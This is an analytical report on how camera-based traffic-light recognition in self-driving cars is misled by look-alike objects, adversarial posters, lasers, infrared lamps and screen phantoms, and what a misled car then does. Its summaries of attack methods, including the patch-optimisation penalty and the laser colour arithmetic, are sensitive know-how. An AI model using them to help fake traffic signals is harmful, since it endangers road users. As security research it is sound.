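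The same precaution would apply to traffic lights because, if all the hard negatives were night scenes, a detector could lower its false-positive count by ignoring lights at night. Neither *GHOST* nor *DASH* tested driving, and the gain on POPE does not measure how many false traffic-light detections a car would avoid.

Developers can also train a network to recognise unfamiliar objects in general by showing it a broad collection of outliers. *Optimizing Three Critical Factors for Practical and Effective OOD Detection Fine-Tuning* (2023) describes a trade-off: a network that becomes better at flagging unfamiliar images may become worse at classifying familiar ones. The paper reports better results on both tasks than four earlier methods. For a car, the familiar images include real red lights, so even a small drop in accuracy on these could do more harm than the look-alikes do.

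### Does colour or shape mislead more?

A model trained on images converts each picture into a long list of numbers, and it treats two pictures as similar if their lists point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for lists that point the same way. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses it to score how confusing a scene is:

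I = max cos(v_target, v_distractor),

where the maximum runs over all the distractors in the image. By this measure, one amber street lamp beside a signal makes a scene more confusing than any number of grey cars.

Lee, Lee and Kim made the most extensive comparison of colour and shape in *Do Vision Models Encode Object-Level Semantic Relatedness?* They gave 20 image models sets of three pictures: an object, a second object related to it in meaning, and an unrelated distractor that resembled the first object in colour or shape. A model was right if it placed the related object closer than the distractor to the first object. Guessing would be right half the time.

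On both test sets, distractors with a similar shape misled 19 of the 20 models more than distractors with a similar colour. The exception was a ResNet-101, an older convolutional design. On the smaller set, which has 400 triplets of objects on plain backgrounds, DINOv2 ViT-B/14 had the largest gap. This model, which was trained on images without labels or captions, was right in 80.00 per cent of cases with a colour-matched distractor and 61.74 per cent with a shape-matched one. On the other set, which has 1,000 triplets of ordinary photographs, its figures were 68.60 and 58.20 per cent.

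These results don't show that similar shape is more dangerous than similar colour on the road. The colour-matched and shape-matched triplets used different pictures, so the shape matches may have been closer than the colour matches. The task was also to judge which everyday objects belong together, whereas a traffic-light detector learns a single category partly defined by colour. Training made a large difference too. Two models with the same ResNet-50 design scored 63.48 and 38.70 per cent against shape-matched distractors on the smaller set, and the higher-scoring one was trained on images with captions.

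*4MT-VLM* (2026) provides weak evidence for the opposite. It tested 16 vision-language models on recognising an arrangement of objects from a new viewpoint. The models were right in 12.9 per cent of trials when the images kept shape but not colour, compared with 25.5 per cent across the other four versions of the images. With colour alone, they scored 25.0 per cent. The paper suggests that colour may have carried more information than shape in these images. However, each trial seems to have offered one correct answer and three distractors, so guessing would give 25 per cent, and removing shape would not lower the score of a model that was already guessing.

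Researchers testing shape sometimes have to prevent a model from using colour as a shortcut. One experiment in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) keeps the colours apart because a model could otherwise score well just by picking the image with the most similar mix of colours. Developers of traffic-light detectors can't block that shortcut, because the car has to respond to the light's colour.

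Two results from Pavlitska and colleagues are more relevant because they come from traffic-light detectors. They took six detectors trained on the Bosch images and tested them on unaltered photographs of the portable light. All six did well when the light was green, with an average precision of at least 0.973 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it was red, their scores ranged from 0.232 to 0.997. The housing was the same in both cases, so the lit lamp must have made the difference. A detector's score falls if it misses the light or gets the colour wrong, so it is unclear which happened.

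Their other result is that limiting the amount of green in a printed patch made its green blobs smaller and reduced the number of false lights the detectors reported. Green areas without a housing can thus be enough to produce a false detection, at least in a pattern that a computer has optimised to fool the detector.

A direct test would take images of real signals, change only the colour or only the outline, and count how often a detector still identified a light. No published experiment seems to have done this with free-standing look-alikes. Until one does, it is reasonable to expect the worst confusion from objects that match a signal in both colour and shape, such as a yellow moon or a red tail light at night.

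### Emergency flashers do something else

The flashing red, blue or yellow lights on a police car or ambulance also disrupt camera systems, but not by resembling traffic lights. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) found this in *PaniCar*, while investigating why Teslas with Autopilot engaged had hit parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented crashes. They used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a car with a flasher on its roof, first off and then on, and ran standard object detectors on the video.

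The detectors' confidence that the picture contained a car stayed above 0.9 with the flasher off, but fluctuated with it on, falling below 0.4 in some frames. In one pair of frames, the detector SSD gave the same car a confidence of 0.98 with the flasher off and 0.03 with it on. In video from another camera, the confidence fluctuated about 1.3 times per second, the same frequency that a light sensor pointed at the flasher measured. The cause is flare, stray light inside the lens that spreads across the picture of the car and changes its colours.

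Similar colour does not cause these swings, since blue, yellow and red flashers all widened them to a similar degree. Darkness and slower shutter speeds made them worse, as expected if the cause was too much light. The detector Faster R-CNN never scored below 0.95 in daylight, but its lowest score in full darkness was 0.59. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame did not make up for the lost detections.

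The flasher therefore makes a detector miss a real car, whereas the moon makes it report a traffic light that isn't there. These errors need different remedies, because training on hard negatives would not help a detector find a car hidden by glare. Feldman and colleagues instead removed flare from the image and added a detector retrained on pictures with artificial flashers, which raised the average confidence in cars by 0.20 for two of the detectors they tested.

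The researchers had no access to Tesla's own detector, so their results suggest a cause for the crashes without proving it. They also tested only the detection of cars. They did not test whether flare from a police car at a junction might hide a real traffic light in the same way, or whether a detector might label a red flasher as a traffic light.

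## Can someone make a false signal on purpose?

Researchers have made false traffic signals with posters, lasers and infrared lamps, and similar tricks with screens and printed advertisements have worked for road signs. Most of the traffic light experiments changed how a real signal looked to the camera, producing a state flip. For a free-standing false signal to work, the software must first detect a traffic light where there is none. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) got a Tesla to do this in *I Can See the Light*, but they recorded only what the car displayed, not whether it would have braked.

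### Patterns computed to fool a network

Some attacks on traffic-light networks change image files rather than anything on the road. A network's scores depend on every pixel, so someone with a copy of the network can calculate changes to each pixel that raise the score for a wrong answer. Each change has almost no effect alone, but thousands together can affect the scores more than the lamp does.

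Traffic lights in the Bosch images are 11 pixels wide on average. A square pattern three times as wide has 33 × 33 pixels with three colour values each, so an attacker can choose 3,267 numbers. If a network has only two classes, red and green, and its raw score for red is 5 higher, softmax converts this to 99.3 per cent red. If each chosen number then shifts the score difference by just 0.002 towards green, the total shift is 6.5 and the output becomes 82 per cent green. In a real network the effects don't simply add up, so the attacker adjusts the numbers in small steps and recalculates the best direction after each one. The usual form of this procedure is projected gradient descent.

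Pavlitska and colleagues describe two earlier studies of this kind. In 2020 Wan and colleagues trained a network to classify only the colour of a light, using 477 images from CARLA, a driving simulator, and then attacked it. Their changes to the images were too small to notice, and each worked only on the image it was made for. *SITAR*, a 2024 study by Yang and Yang, used 400 selected images to attack Apollo's whole recognition sequence, which consists of a map region, a detector and a colour classifier. An attack counted as a success if the detector missed the light or put its box in the wrong place, or if the classifier got the colour wrong.

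Both methods require the attacker to alter the image after the camera has taken it. Someone with that much control over a car's computer has simpler ways to cause a crash. The two studies are evidence that the networks are fragile, but they don't show that an object beside the road could cause the same errors.

### A poster under the traffic light

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to make a model misread the scene around it. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska and colleagues in Karlsruhe, Germany, tested such patches on traffic-light detectors. Lamps are harder to reach than road signs, which makes covering them with stickers impractical, so the group placed the patch directly under the signal, where poles often carry posters.

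The researchers assumed that the attacker has the network's design, trained weights and training images. An attacker could have all of these for open-source software, but carmakers generally keep their networks secret. The paper reports no test of a patch on any network other than the one it was computed for, so it is unclear how well an attacker without this access would do. The researchers also required a single pattern to work on many images, because a poster can't change from frame to frame.

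An attacker might want to turn red into green, which could send a car into crossing traffic, or green into red, which could stop it in front of the vehicles behind. The paper rates the second as more critical, yet the experiments it describes pursue the first. To compute a patch, the software repeatedly adjusts the pattern to reduce a total penalty:

L = α·L_class + β·L_box + γ·L_smooth + δ·L_green.

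The first term falls as the detector's label for the light moves from red to green. The second keeps the detector's box on the real light. The third penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and the fourth penalises green areas in the pattern, because these can make the detector report an extra light on the poster. The weights α, β, γ and δ balance the four terms. For the printed versions, the group also tilted, shifted, brightened and darkened the pattern at random during the computation, so that it would not depend on one exact view.

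The group first tested the patches digitally, inserting them into images from four datasets (BSTLD, LISA, HDTLR and DTLD) and running the YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 detectors on the results. The Bosch images (BSTLD) were the easiest to attack, possibly because their detector has only four labels to choose from, compared with seven for LISA, 16 for HDTLR and 20 for DTLD. On LISA and HDTLR, the patches also sometimes made the detector miss the real light or report a light on the patch itself. Patches aimed at red arrows also changed the labels of some green arrows, because the arrow symbols look similar. YOLOv8, the newer detector, was slightly harder to fool than YOLOv7.

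The paper describes the attacks in these tests as strong on all four datasets, but it illustrates the results with pictures and gives no success rates, so readers can't tell whether a patch flipped nearly every light or only a good share of them.

The second round used printed patches and the portable roadworks light. The group chose a YOLOv7 model, the detector that read the light best without a patch, so a weak detector can't explain the errors. They tried patches 45, 60 and 75 cm wide, or 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times the width of the signal. The 45 cm patch stopped suppressing detection of the red light as the camera moved further away. The two larger ones worked about equally well at all the distances tested. A 60 cm patch has 1.8 times the area of a 45 cm one, which gives the pattern more pixels in the camera image.

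In these photographs, when the computation included the term that keeps the box on the real light, the printed patch made the detector miss the red light but not report a green one. Without that term, the detector also reported green. The group then used Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of an image that contributed most to an output, and found a strongly "green" area at the top of the second poster. The detector therefore seems to have missed the red light and separately detected a green one on the paper just below it, rather than simply relabeling the red light as green.

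### The posters on a test road

Pavlitska and colleagues then tested the patches against a converted Audi Q5 as it drove itself around a closed site at their institute with about 2 km of road. The car's traffic-light software, ATLAS, combines YOLO detections from several cameras with earlier frames and a detailed map, then outputs one decision for the car's own lane. The group computed the patches from pictures of three traffic lights on the site, so these patches might not have worked on lights elsewhere.

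ATLAS was much harder to fool than a single detector, and the result depended heavily on the conditions:

| Condition | Result at a red light |
|---|---|
| Several signals for the car's lane, patch under one | The unaltered signal prevailed and the car chose the correct manoeuvre |
| One signal, bright clear sky | Confidence fell slightly, but red never became green |
| One signal, overcast sky | Red sometimes became green |
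| Medium distance | Red became green reliably, and the car kept its speed |
| Less than 7 m | The output at times switched rapidly between red and green, and the car alternated between keeping its speed and braking fully |
| Less than 2 m | The output returned to red, but the car stopped beyond the line |

These results are the best evidence that a printed object can make a self-driving car run a red light, because they come from a moving car running complete self-driving software. They are also imprecise. The paper does not give the number of runs, and it describes the flips as both reliable at medium distance and inconsistent in cloudy weather. It gives the distance to the light as 1 to 7 metres but also compares distances below 7 metres with longer ones, so the meaning of "medium" is unclear. The largest poster in this test, 80 cm wide, worked best, and the group considered anything bigger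 unrealistic. The paper does not explain why the weather affected the results.

ATLAS checks detections against its map, yet a false green got through. Three details in the paper suggest that the car may have accepted a false green light on the poster because it was close enough to a signal's mapped position. ATLAS accepts a box that is slightly away from the mapped position of a light. The patches computed for the test looked more like traffic lights than the earlier ones did. The two penalty terms meant to prevent invented lights, L_box and L_green, had not led to successful attacks on this car. This explanation is not in the paper, and testing it would require the positions of the boxes during the flips. If it is right, a computation set up to change the label of a real light produced a look-alike instead.

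### Would a car ignore an invented light?

ATLAS filters out invented lights, according to Pavlitska and colleagues, who had set aside deliberate fabrication as implausible. Other researchers have also avoided this kind of attack. In *Rolling Colors*, a study of lasers, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) assumed that an attacker can't build a false traffic light, and in the slides for their talk they dismissed the idea as "Probably not the best idea". In *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks*, Bhupathiraju, Sugawara and colleagues (2024) argue that pedestrians or officials would easily recognise a fake structure.

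This is two objections, one about software and one about people. The software objection is much weaker for a car without a map, which has to judge from the image whether the object has a believable size, height and housing and moves past as a fixed object would. The Tesla that mistook the moon for a series of yellow lights was on a highway, where a traffic light is very unlikely.

Even with a map, the software is easiest to fool close to a real signal, because it could select a false light instead of the real one, as Apollo could if the false light were inside its search region. An attacker who wants to cause a collision would therefore want a false green near a real signal. A false red could stop a car on an open road with no real signal nearby, but the map would show that no signal exists there.

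The second objection, that people would notice, is sound for anything that stays in view and looks like a traffic light. *Invisible Reflections* (2024), a paper on directing infrared laser light at traffic signs, also treats visibility as the main limitation of stickers, shadows and projected patterns. But some pranksters don't mind being seen. Jason Carr, for example, stopped Waymo taxis with a stop-sign shirt. Other attacks are hard to notice because they are very brief or use light that people can't see.

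### Pictures on screens and in advertisements

A phantom is a flat image, projected, printed or shown on a screen, that a driving system treats as a real object. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance system), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested phantoms on a Tesla Model X and on the Mobileye 630, a windscreen camera that warns the driver but does not control the car. The Tesla braked for a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road, and the Mobileye reported a false speed limit from a projected sign.

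*Demo*, a short 2021 paper by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, describes how the researchers then hid a stop sign in half a second of a McDonald's video advertisement. They played the advertisement on a 42-inch television on a campus road, using the television in place of a digital billboard because they did not want to break into a real one. The Tesla approached with Autopilot engaged, detected the sign in the upper left corner of the screen and stopped in the middle of the road.

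Accounts differ on how briefly the sign could appear and still work. Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a reprint of a WIRED magazine report, gives 0.42 seconds for reliably fooling the Tesla and an eighth of a second for the Mobileye. The project's own web page gives 125 milliseconds, also an eighth of a second, for the sign that stopped the Tesla, so it may have used the Mobileye's figure by mistake.

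A camera running at 30 frames a second captures about 12 frames in 0.42 seconds and three or four in an eighth of a second. A false signal of either length would pass a filter like the Toronto car's, which requires only two consecutive frames.

The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which did not confirm the object. Nassi and colleagues believe that Tesla followed a "better safe than sorry" policy in which the camera alone could make the car brake. Tesla told the researchers, in a reply quoted in the WIRED report, that Autopilot is meant for an attentive driver who is ready to take over. Charlie Miller, a security specialist at the robotaxi company Cruise, said in the same report that lidar would have defeated the attack because it measures distance and does not detect the picture on a billboard. The researchers had not tested a car with lidar. Nassi answered that a system that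 ignores everything its other sensors fail to confirm will probably have some accidents. His team also built a detector for phantoms that uses only the camera.

A phantom can be printed instead of shown on a screen. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) used a printed lottery advertisement whose circled winning numbers already resembled speed-limit signs. They changed one number from 35 to 30, because the Mobileye 630 PRO did not recognise 35 km/h signs, and fixed the advertisement to the back of a car. A second car with the Mobileye followed in a closed car park, and the device reported a limit of 30 km/h.

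The device also read a speed limit of 50 km/h from a number that the researchers had not altered. That half of the demonstration was in effect an accidental look-alike, and an ordinary copy of the advertisement on a bus might have produced the same reading. The paper presents this as a way to make cars speed up, but this Mobileye model only displays the limit and the driver decides what to do.

In two preliminary tests, the researchers drove towards projected signs at about 25 km/h. The Mobileye accepted signs in colours that no real sign has, and it accepted a sign projected onto the leaves of a tree. The researchers concluded that it classified signs by shape, without using colour or surroundings.

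The phantoms in these experiments were road signs, a pedestrian and a car, not traffic lights, so any conclusion about traffic lights is indirect. The result on colour can't apply to them, because a system that ignored colour could not read a traffic light. The result on surroundings might apply, because a detector that accepts a speed limit sign in a tree has not learned where signs belong, and a traffic-light detector trained in a similar way may have the same gap.

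A screen has an advantage over paper as a false signal because it gives off light, as a lamp does. But a Tesla displayed the flags at the service station as traffic lights even though they gave off no light. A car must stop whenever it detects a stop sign, even a false one, whereas a false green light changes nothing unless the software follows it instead of a real red one.

Miller's argument about lidar covers only part of the problem, because lidar can reveal that a supposed signal head is part of a flat panel but can't reject a solid model with the right outline. *bAdvertisement* makes the same point about three-dimensional copies of road signs.

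### Light aimed at the camera

A laser aimed at a camera can change the colours in its image without changing the scene. Yan and colleagues did this by exploiting the rolling shutter, which most car cameras use to record an image row by row from top to bottom. A brief flash tints only the rows being recorded at that moment, leaving a coloured stripe across the image. If the stripe covers a traffic light, the software may misread the light's colour.

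Their model of the stripe is a simple sum for each colour channel:

recorded value = min(original value + added light, 255).

The laser can only add light, so it can't remove the red of a red lamp. Suppose a lit red lamp has red, green and blue values of 200, 40 and 20, and the unlit green lamp below it has values of 20, 30 and 25. Green laser light that adds 20, 200 and 40 to both lamps changes the red lamp to 220, 240 and 60, which is yellow. It changes the unlit lamp to 40, 230 and 65, which is clearly green. The software then receives an image with a yellow lamp at the top and an apparently lit green lamp at the bottom. This contradiction may be one reason why attempts to turn red into green often failed.

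Yan and colleagues tested the attack in three stages, first with simulated stripes on road images, then with a real laser and stationary cameras, and finally on a moving car. They used Apollo's software throughout and a second open-source system in the stationary tests.

| Test | Red read as green | Green read as red |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated stripes on road images | 45 of 248 lights (18%) | 86 of 250 lights (34%) |
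| Real laser, stationary, average of five cameras and two systems | 21% | 54% |
| Moving car, laser aimed from the roadside | 16 of 38 runs (42%) | 9 of 50 runs (18%) |

The 54 per cent is the average of the figures for each camera and system, while the paper's text gives 45 per cent. By the same averaging, the software failed to detect a red light at all in 40 per cent of stationary trials and a green light in 35 per cent. The most vulnerable camera had a sensor believed to be the one in Tesla's cars. With that camera, the attack turned red into green in 30 per cent of trials and green into red in 86 per cent.

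Later papers, including *Fool the Stoplight*, describe the attack as stronger from green to red. That is true of the simulated and stationary tests, but in the moving test, which was the most realistic, the attack was stronger from red to green. The original paper doesn't explain the reversal. It attributes the low overall success rate to unsteady aiming, but that should have affected both directions.

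In the moving test, a researcher aimed by hand from 40 to 80 metres away and kept the beam on the camera in 77 of 88 runs, at up to 20 km/h. When the group put the laser inside the car, which removed the problem of aiming, the attack succeeded over several consecutive frames in 23 of 27 runs. The group only analysed the recorded video from these tests, so no car ran a red light. They then replayed their best results in a simulator, where a car controlled by Apollo began to brake or move off within half a second of the change. In some runs it drove through a red light into traffic or stopped in the middle of the junction.

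The attacker also cannot know when the camera starts each image, so where the stripe falls depends partly on luck. Yan and colleagues suggest that camera makers could record the rows in random order, which would scatter the stripe across the whole image.

Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) used the same weakness less precisely in *They See Me Rollin'*. They placed stripes anywhere in the image, without singling out traffic lights, and hid up to 75 per cent of the objects that standard detectors would otherwise have found. Hiding an object with a stripe is easier than giving it a chosen colour, since any stripe that disrupts the outline may be enough. Hiding a traffic light is also less dangerous than changing its colour if the car has a map, because software like Apollo stops when it doesn't detect a mapped light.

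### Light aimed into the signal

Bhupathiraju and colleagues aimed a laser at the traffic light instead of the car. Older signals have an ordinary bulb in each lamp and a mirror behind it that reflects the light forward. The mirror also scatters laser light that enters through the lens, so an unlit lamp seems to glow. The attacker doesn't have to follow a moving car or match the timing of its camera.

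The group tested three networks that classify the state of a light: Apollo's, Autoware's and one trained by the group on LISA images. With the traffic light switched off, as in a power cut, a green laser in the green lamp made all three output green, and a red laser in the red lamp made all three output red. This is close to creating a signal from nothing, because the housing is real but no lamp is lit.

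When the traffic light was working, the networks responded differently to the false light. Visible green light made Apollo's network read a red signal as green. Autoware's network never read red as green, though under visible light it wrongly added a right-turn arrow to the red. The network trained on LISA still read red correctly under visible light, but read it as "go" under infrared. A weakness in one network therefore doesn't prove that another has it, even when the false light is identical.

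Bhupathiraju and colleagues moved a camera from 20 metres to 5 metres from the signal to imitate an approaching car. The network trained on LISA read the red light as green in 86 per cent of frames and misread the green light in all of them. These figures are far higher than those in *Rolling Colors*, but the test was much easier. The camera moved at 2.6 km/h, slower than a normal walk, and the test was indoors in light of about 110 lux. Even an overcast day is usually at least ten times as bright, and the researchers say that outdoor attacks might need a stronger laser. They also gave the networks a light to classify, without testing whether a detector would find it first.

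The attack depends on the mirror, so the results may not hold for LED signals. Bhupathiraju and colleagues note that bulbs were still widely used in 2024 because replacement is slow. They also note that the real lamp stays lit during the attack. Software could treat two lamps lit at once as a warning, since that combination is unusual.

### A red light that only the camera can see

Some car cameras don't filter out infrared light, which people can't see, and record it as magenta, a colour close to red. Wang and colleagues put infrared lamps in a model traffic light, 31 cm on its longest side, and placed it in front of a Tesla Model 3. The car's screen showed a red traffic light and, when the lamps were brighter, a stop line. A driver would have seen a small traffic light that was switched off.

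This experiment is the clearest evidence against the claim that an invented traffic light is too implausible to work. A production car displayed the object as a real signal even though it was free-standing and far too small. Wang and colleagues concluded that Tesla's software did not check the size of a traffic light. Size is difficult to check from a single image because a 31 cm model at 10 metres looks as tall as a full-size, one-metre signal at 32 metres. The software would need a separate estimate of the distance to tell them apart.

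Tesla's software did check an object's position in some way. When the researchers set the model traffic light too low, the screen showed an obstacle instead of a traffic light. A height rule would also exclude many tail lights and shop windows, but not the moon.

The false signal worked only within about 10 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.7 seconds. Wang and colleagues describe the display but report no run in which the false light made the car brake. Tesla has since replaced the software.

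Later work supports the physical principle. Bhupathiraju and colleagues used infrared light and an automotive camera to change the output of all three of their networks, and *Invisible Reflections* relies on the same sensitivity to infrared for traffic signs. An infrared filter would remove the effect, but Wang and colleagues object that filters would make each camera 10 to 15 per cent more expensive and worsen its performance at night, when the extra infrared light helps it record the road.

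## What does a misled car do at a red light?

A false traffic light does harm only if it changes what the car does, which depends on the real signal at the time. The most dangerous case is a false green at a real red, because the car may enter the junction while other traffic is crossing. A false red mostly causes needless braking, which endangers whoever is behind.

| Real situation | Car acts on a false red | Car acts on a false green |
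|---|---|---|
| Open road, no signal | It brakes for nothing, and a following vehicle may hit it | Usually nothing changes, because the car was free to go anyway |
| Real signal is green | It stops at a junction where the drivers behind expect it to go | Nothing changes |
| Real signal is red | It stops, as it should | It may run the red light |

Some of these outcomes depend on the software. A Tesla that slows for every light it detects, as the manual describes, could also slow for a false green on an open road. A false red beside a real red is harmless until the real signal turns green, when it could keep the car stopped. A false yellow acts much like a false red if the car still has room to stop.

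The table also doesn't show what happens when the software detects both a red and a green for the same lane. A cautious rule is to stop if any relevant light is red. Under that rule, a single false red stops the car, but a false green has no effect as long as the software also detects the real red. The rule therefore reduces violations but causes more needless stops.

### Braking for a false red

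Phantom braking is braking for something that is not there or does not require it. The danger depends largely on how hard the car brakes. Suppose two cars travel at 50 km/h, one second (13.9 metres) apart. The first brakes at 7 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, travelling 20.8 metres in that time, and then brakes equally hard. Both cars have the same braking distance, so the 13.9-metre gap is too short and the second car hits the first.

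If the first car brakes at only 3 m/s² and the driver behind reacts as before, the gap never falls below about 8 metres. Jordan Nelson described only a slight hesitation when his Tesla mistook the moon for a yellow light, which would be milder still. But a false detection can still cause a collision, as happened when a Li Auto car braked for a picture of a truck.

The largest public record of phantom braking comes from an investigation by the US regulator NHTSA into Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. *ODI Resume* (2022), which opened the case, lists 354 complaints and no crashes among an estimated 416,000 cars. *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182 reports by the time NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026.

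The complaints described cars slowing suddenly at higher speeds with no vehicle or obstacle ahead in their lane. NHTSA cited a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers" when it closed the case, but added that the closure did not rule out a safety defect. The BRAKE Report (2026), a trade publication, gives another reason for the closure, a fall in reports from 45 in 2024 to three in the first months of 2026. Reports could have fallen because the software improved, or because owners got used to the problem or stopped reporting it.

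This record contains little evidence about false red lights. The complaints concern braking when there was no obstacle, and a driver whose car brakes for no visible reason often can't tell what the software detected. The cars also typically slowed suddenly at speed, whereas a car that acts on a false red light may stop completely and stay there. On a fast road, a stationary car is a different hazard from one that slows briefly. A driver approaching at 80 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 69 metres to stop, even when braking hard.

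At a junction with a real green light, speeds are usually lower, but the driver behind sees the green and has less reason to expect the car in front to stop. No public count seems to separate needless stops at green lights from other phantom braking.

### Why a wrong "go" should be rare

Fairfield and Urmson argued in their 2011 paper that a false green would seldom make a car run a red light, because the software would also have to miss every real red light that applies to the car. If it detects even one of them, the car obeys the red. If it misses them all but detects no green, the car still has no permission to go.

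For a junction with two signal heads facing the car, the argument amounts to a multiplication:

P(wrong "go") = P(head 1 missed) × P(head 2 missed) × P(false green).

Each probability here is for a whole approach to a red light, because filtering over time would usually remove an error in a single frame. Suppose the software misses each of the two signal heads on 1 per cent of approaches and detects a false green on 0.1 per cent. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1 in 10 million.

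Multiplying in this way is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that missing one head makes it no more likely that the software will miss the other. Low sun behind a junction can wash out both heads at once, and a tall truck can block the view of both. The correct formula for such cases is

P(wrong "go") = P(both heads missed) × P(false green, given that both are missed).

If all the misses have the same cause, the software misses both heads on 1 per cent of approaches and the result is 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the earlier figure. The next table adds four variations. All the percentages are invented to show how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

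| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of a wrong "go" per red light |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads, independent errors | 1% × 1% × 0.1% | 1 in 10 million |
| One cause hides both heads | 1% × 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| The same cause also raises the chance of a false green to 1% | 1% × 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| The software reads one red head as green and misses the other | 2 × 0.1% × 1% | 1 in 50,000 |
| The software keeps only one light, and a false green wins half the time | 0.1% × 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
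| The software treats "no light detected" as permission to go, and one cause hides both heads | 1% | 1 in 100 |

A state flip, in which the software reads a red head as green, is more dangerous than a look-alike with the same probability because a single error both removes a real red and supplies a green. The row for this case includes a factor of two because either head could be the misread one. At a junction with only one head, a flip needs no second error, while a look-alike must still coincide with a missed red if the software gives priority to red.

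That priority disappears if the software keeps only one candidate for each mapped light, as Apollo does. A false green could then replace a real red that the detector had found and labelled correctly. The 50 per cent in the table is an assumed rate at which the false light would be chosen over the real one, and nobody has published a measured rate.

If the software treats finding no light as permission to go, the car can run a red light without detecting a false green. Apollo avoids this error by stopping when it can't detect a light that is on its map, but the network built by Zou and colleagues could make it.

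The argument also depends on the software using the right lights, so the multiplication leaves out errors like the one in the simulated GPS attack, in which Apollo followed the signal at the next intersection.

A fixed look-alike also weakens the argument because an average error rate can hide a single bad location. Suppose one junction in a thousand has a green shop sign that the detector always labels as a green light, and false greens never occur elsewhere. The average chance of a false green is still 0.1 per cent, but at that junction it is 100 per cent, so a wrong "go" happens whenever the software misses the real reds. That is once in 10,000 red lights if the misses are independent and once in 100 if one cause hides both heads. In the second case, a commuter who meets that red light 400 times a year should expect about four wrong "go" decisions.

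The poster tests in Karlsruhe fit the argument fairly well, since the false green prevailed only where the car's lane had a single signal. Extra signal heads seem to protect a car against a local disturbance. But this evidence comes from one car and a few junctions, and the posters did not disturb every head at once.

### When the software recovers too late

A false green may last only part of the approach. As the car gets closer, the real signal takes up more pixels, the angle to the look-alike changes, and the software may correct itself. Whether that prevents a violation depends on how much road is left. The distance a car needs is

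d = v·t + v²/(2a),

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes take effect and a is the deceleration. At 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, a delay of 0.3 seconds uses up 2.5 metres. Braking at 7 m/s² takes another 5 metres, so the car needs about 7.5 metres in total.

The requirement rises quickly with speed, because the braking distance grows with its square. It also rises if the correction comes from a human driver, who may take 1.5 seconds to notice the error and press the brake:

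| Speed | Distance needed with a 0.3 s delay | Distance needed with a 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 7.5 m | 17.5 m |
| 50 km/h | 17.9 m | 34.6 m |
| 70 km/h | 32.8 m | 56.2 m |

If the software corrects the error 5 metres before the stop line, a car at 30 km/h crosses the line at about 21 km/h and stops 2.5 metres beyond it, perhaps on a pedestrian crossing. At 50 km/h, it crosses the line at about 48 km/h and stops 13 metres beyond it, which at many junctions is in the middle. On a wet road, the car crosses the line faster and stops farther beyond it in both cases.

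An unstable reading also lengthens the stop. The Karlsruhe car at times swung between full braking and driving on. If a car at 30 km/h braked only half the time, it would decelerate at about 3.5 m/s² on average and need roughly 12 metres to stop instead of 7.5. The swings are hard for a following driver to anticipate.

If a car detects a red light too late, braking may no longer be safer than continuing. Suppose a car at 50 km/h detects the light 5 metres before a junction that is 25 metres across. If it continues, it needs about 2.5 seconds to clear the far side, counting its own length. If it brakes, it stops in the path of crossing traffic and has to wait there or find a way out. The better choice depends on whether anything is coming, so a planner that brakes for every red light could leave the car blocking the junction for longer than it would have taken to cross.

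The same distances apply to a false red that appears late. The infrared model light that a Tesla displayed as real worked only within about 10 metres. A car could stop in that distance from 30 km/h but not from 50 km/h. If such a light stood just before a junction with a real green, a faster car that braked for it could stop inside the junction.

A car that has already stopped is easier for a driver to control. If it wrongly moves off at 2 m/s² and the driver brakes after 1.5 seconds, it travels about 3 metres before stopping again. But the driver has to be watching the signal to react in that time, and has little reason to expect a mistake when the car has just stopped correctly.

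### Have look-alikes caused real violations?

No published investigation seems to attribute a red-light violation on a public road to a look-alike. Regulators and journalists have documented many violations by Tesla and Waymo cars, but a witness sees only that the car went through the red light, and at least five different errors can lead to that. They would leave different traces in the car's own records:

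| Error | What the records would contain |
|---|---|
| Missed signal (vanishing) | No detection at the position of the real red light |
| Misread signal (state flip) | A detection on the real red light, labelled green |
| Look-alike (fabrication) | A detection on some other object, labelled green and used for the car's lane |
| Wrong signal chosen (relevance error) | A real green light, correctly labelled, that belongs to another lane or junction |
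| Planning error | A correct red light for the car's lane, followed by a decision to go |

Fairfield and Urmson's argument implies that a look-alike would often cause an error only if the software also missed the real signal. To establish that a look-alike was responsible, an investigator would need the camera images and the positions of the software's detections.

#### The NHTSA investigation of Tesla

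The largest collection of cases is in PE25012, an investigation NHTSA opened on 7 October 2025 into traffic violations by Teslas with FSD engaged. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 58 incidents, from 44 complaints and 14 crash and media reports. The incidents include 14 crashes and 23 injuries, but no deaths.

The 58 incidents include at most 25 reports of red-light violations: 18 complaints, one media report and six crash reports. Four of the six crashes caused injuries. Many of the 58 incidents instead involve cars that entered an opposing lane or went straight from a turn-only lane.

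The complaints also describe different failures. Some complainants said that the car did not stop fully or did not stay stopped until the light changed, and others said that it failed to detect or display the correct signal state. The detection and display complaints suggest a perception problem, but the car could show the wrong state because it missed the signal, misread it or mistook another object for a traffic light. A car that stops and then leaves too early may have a different problem.

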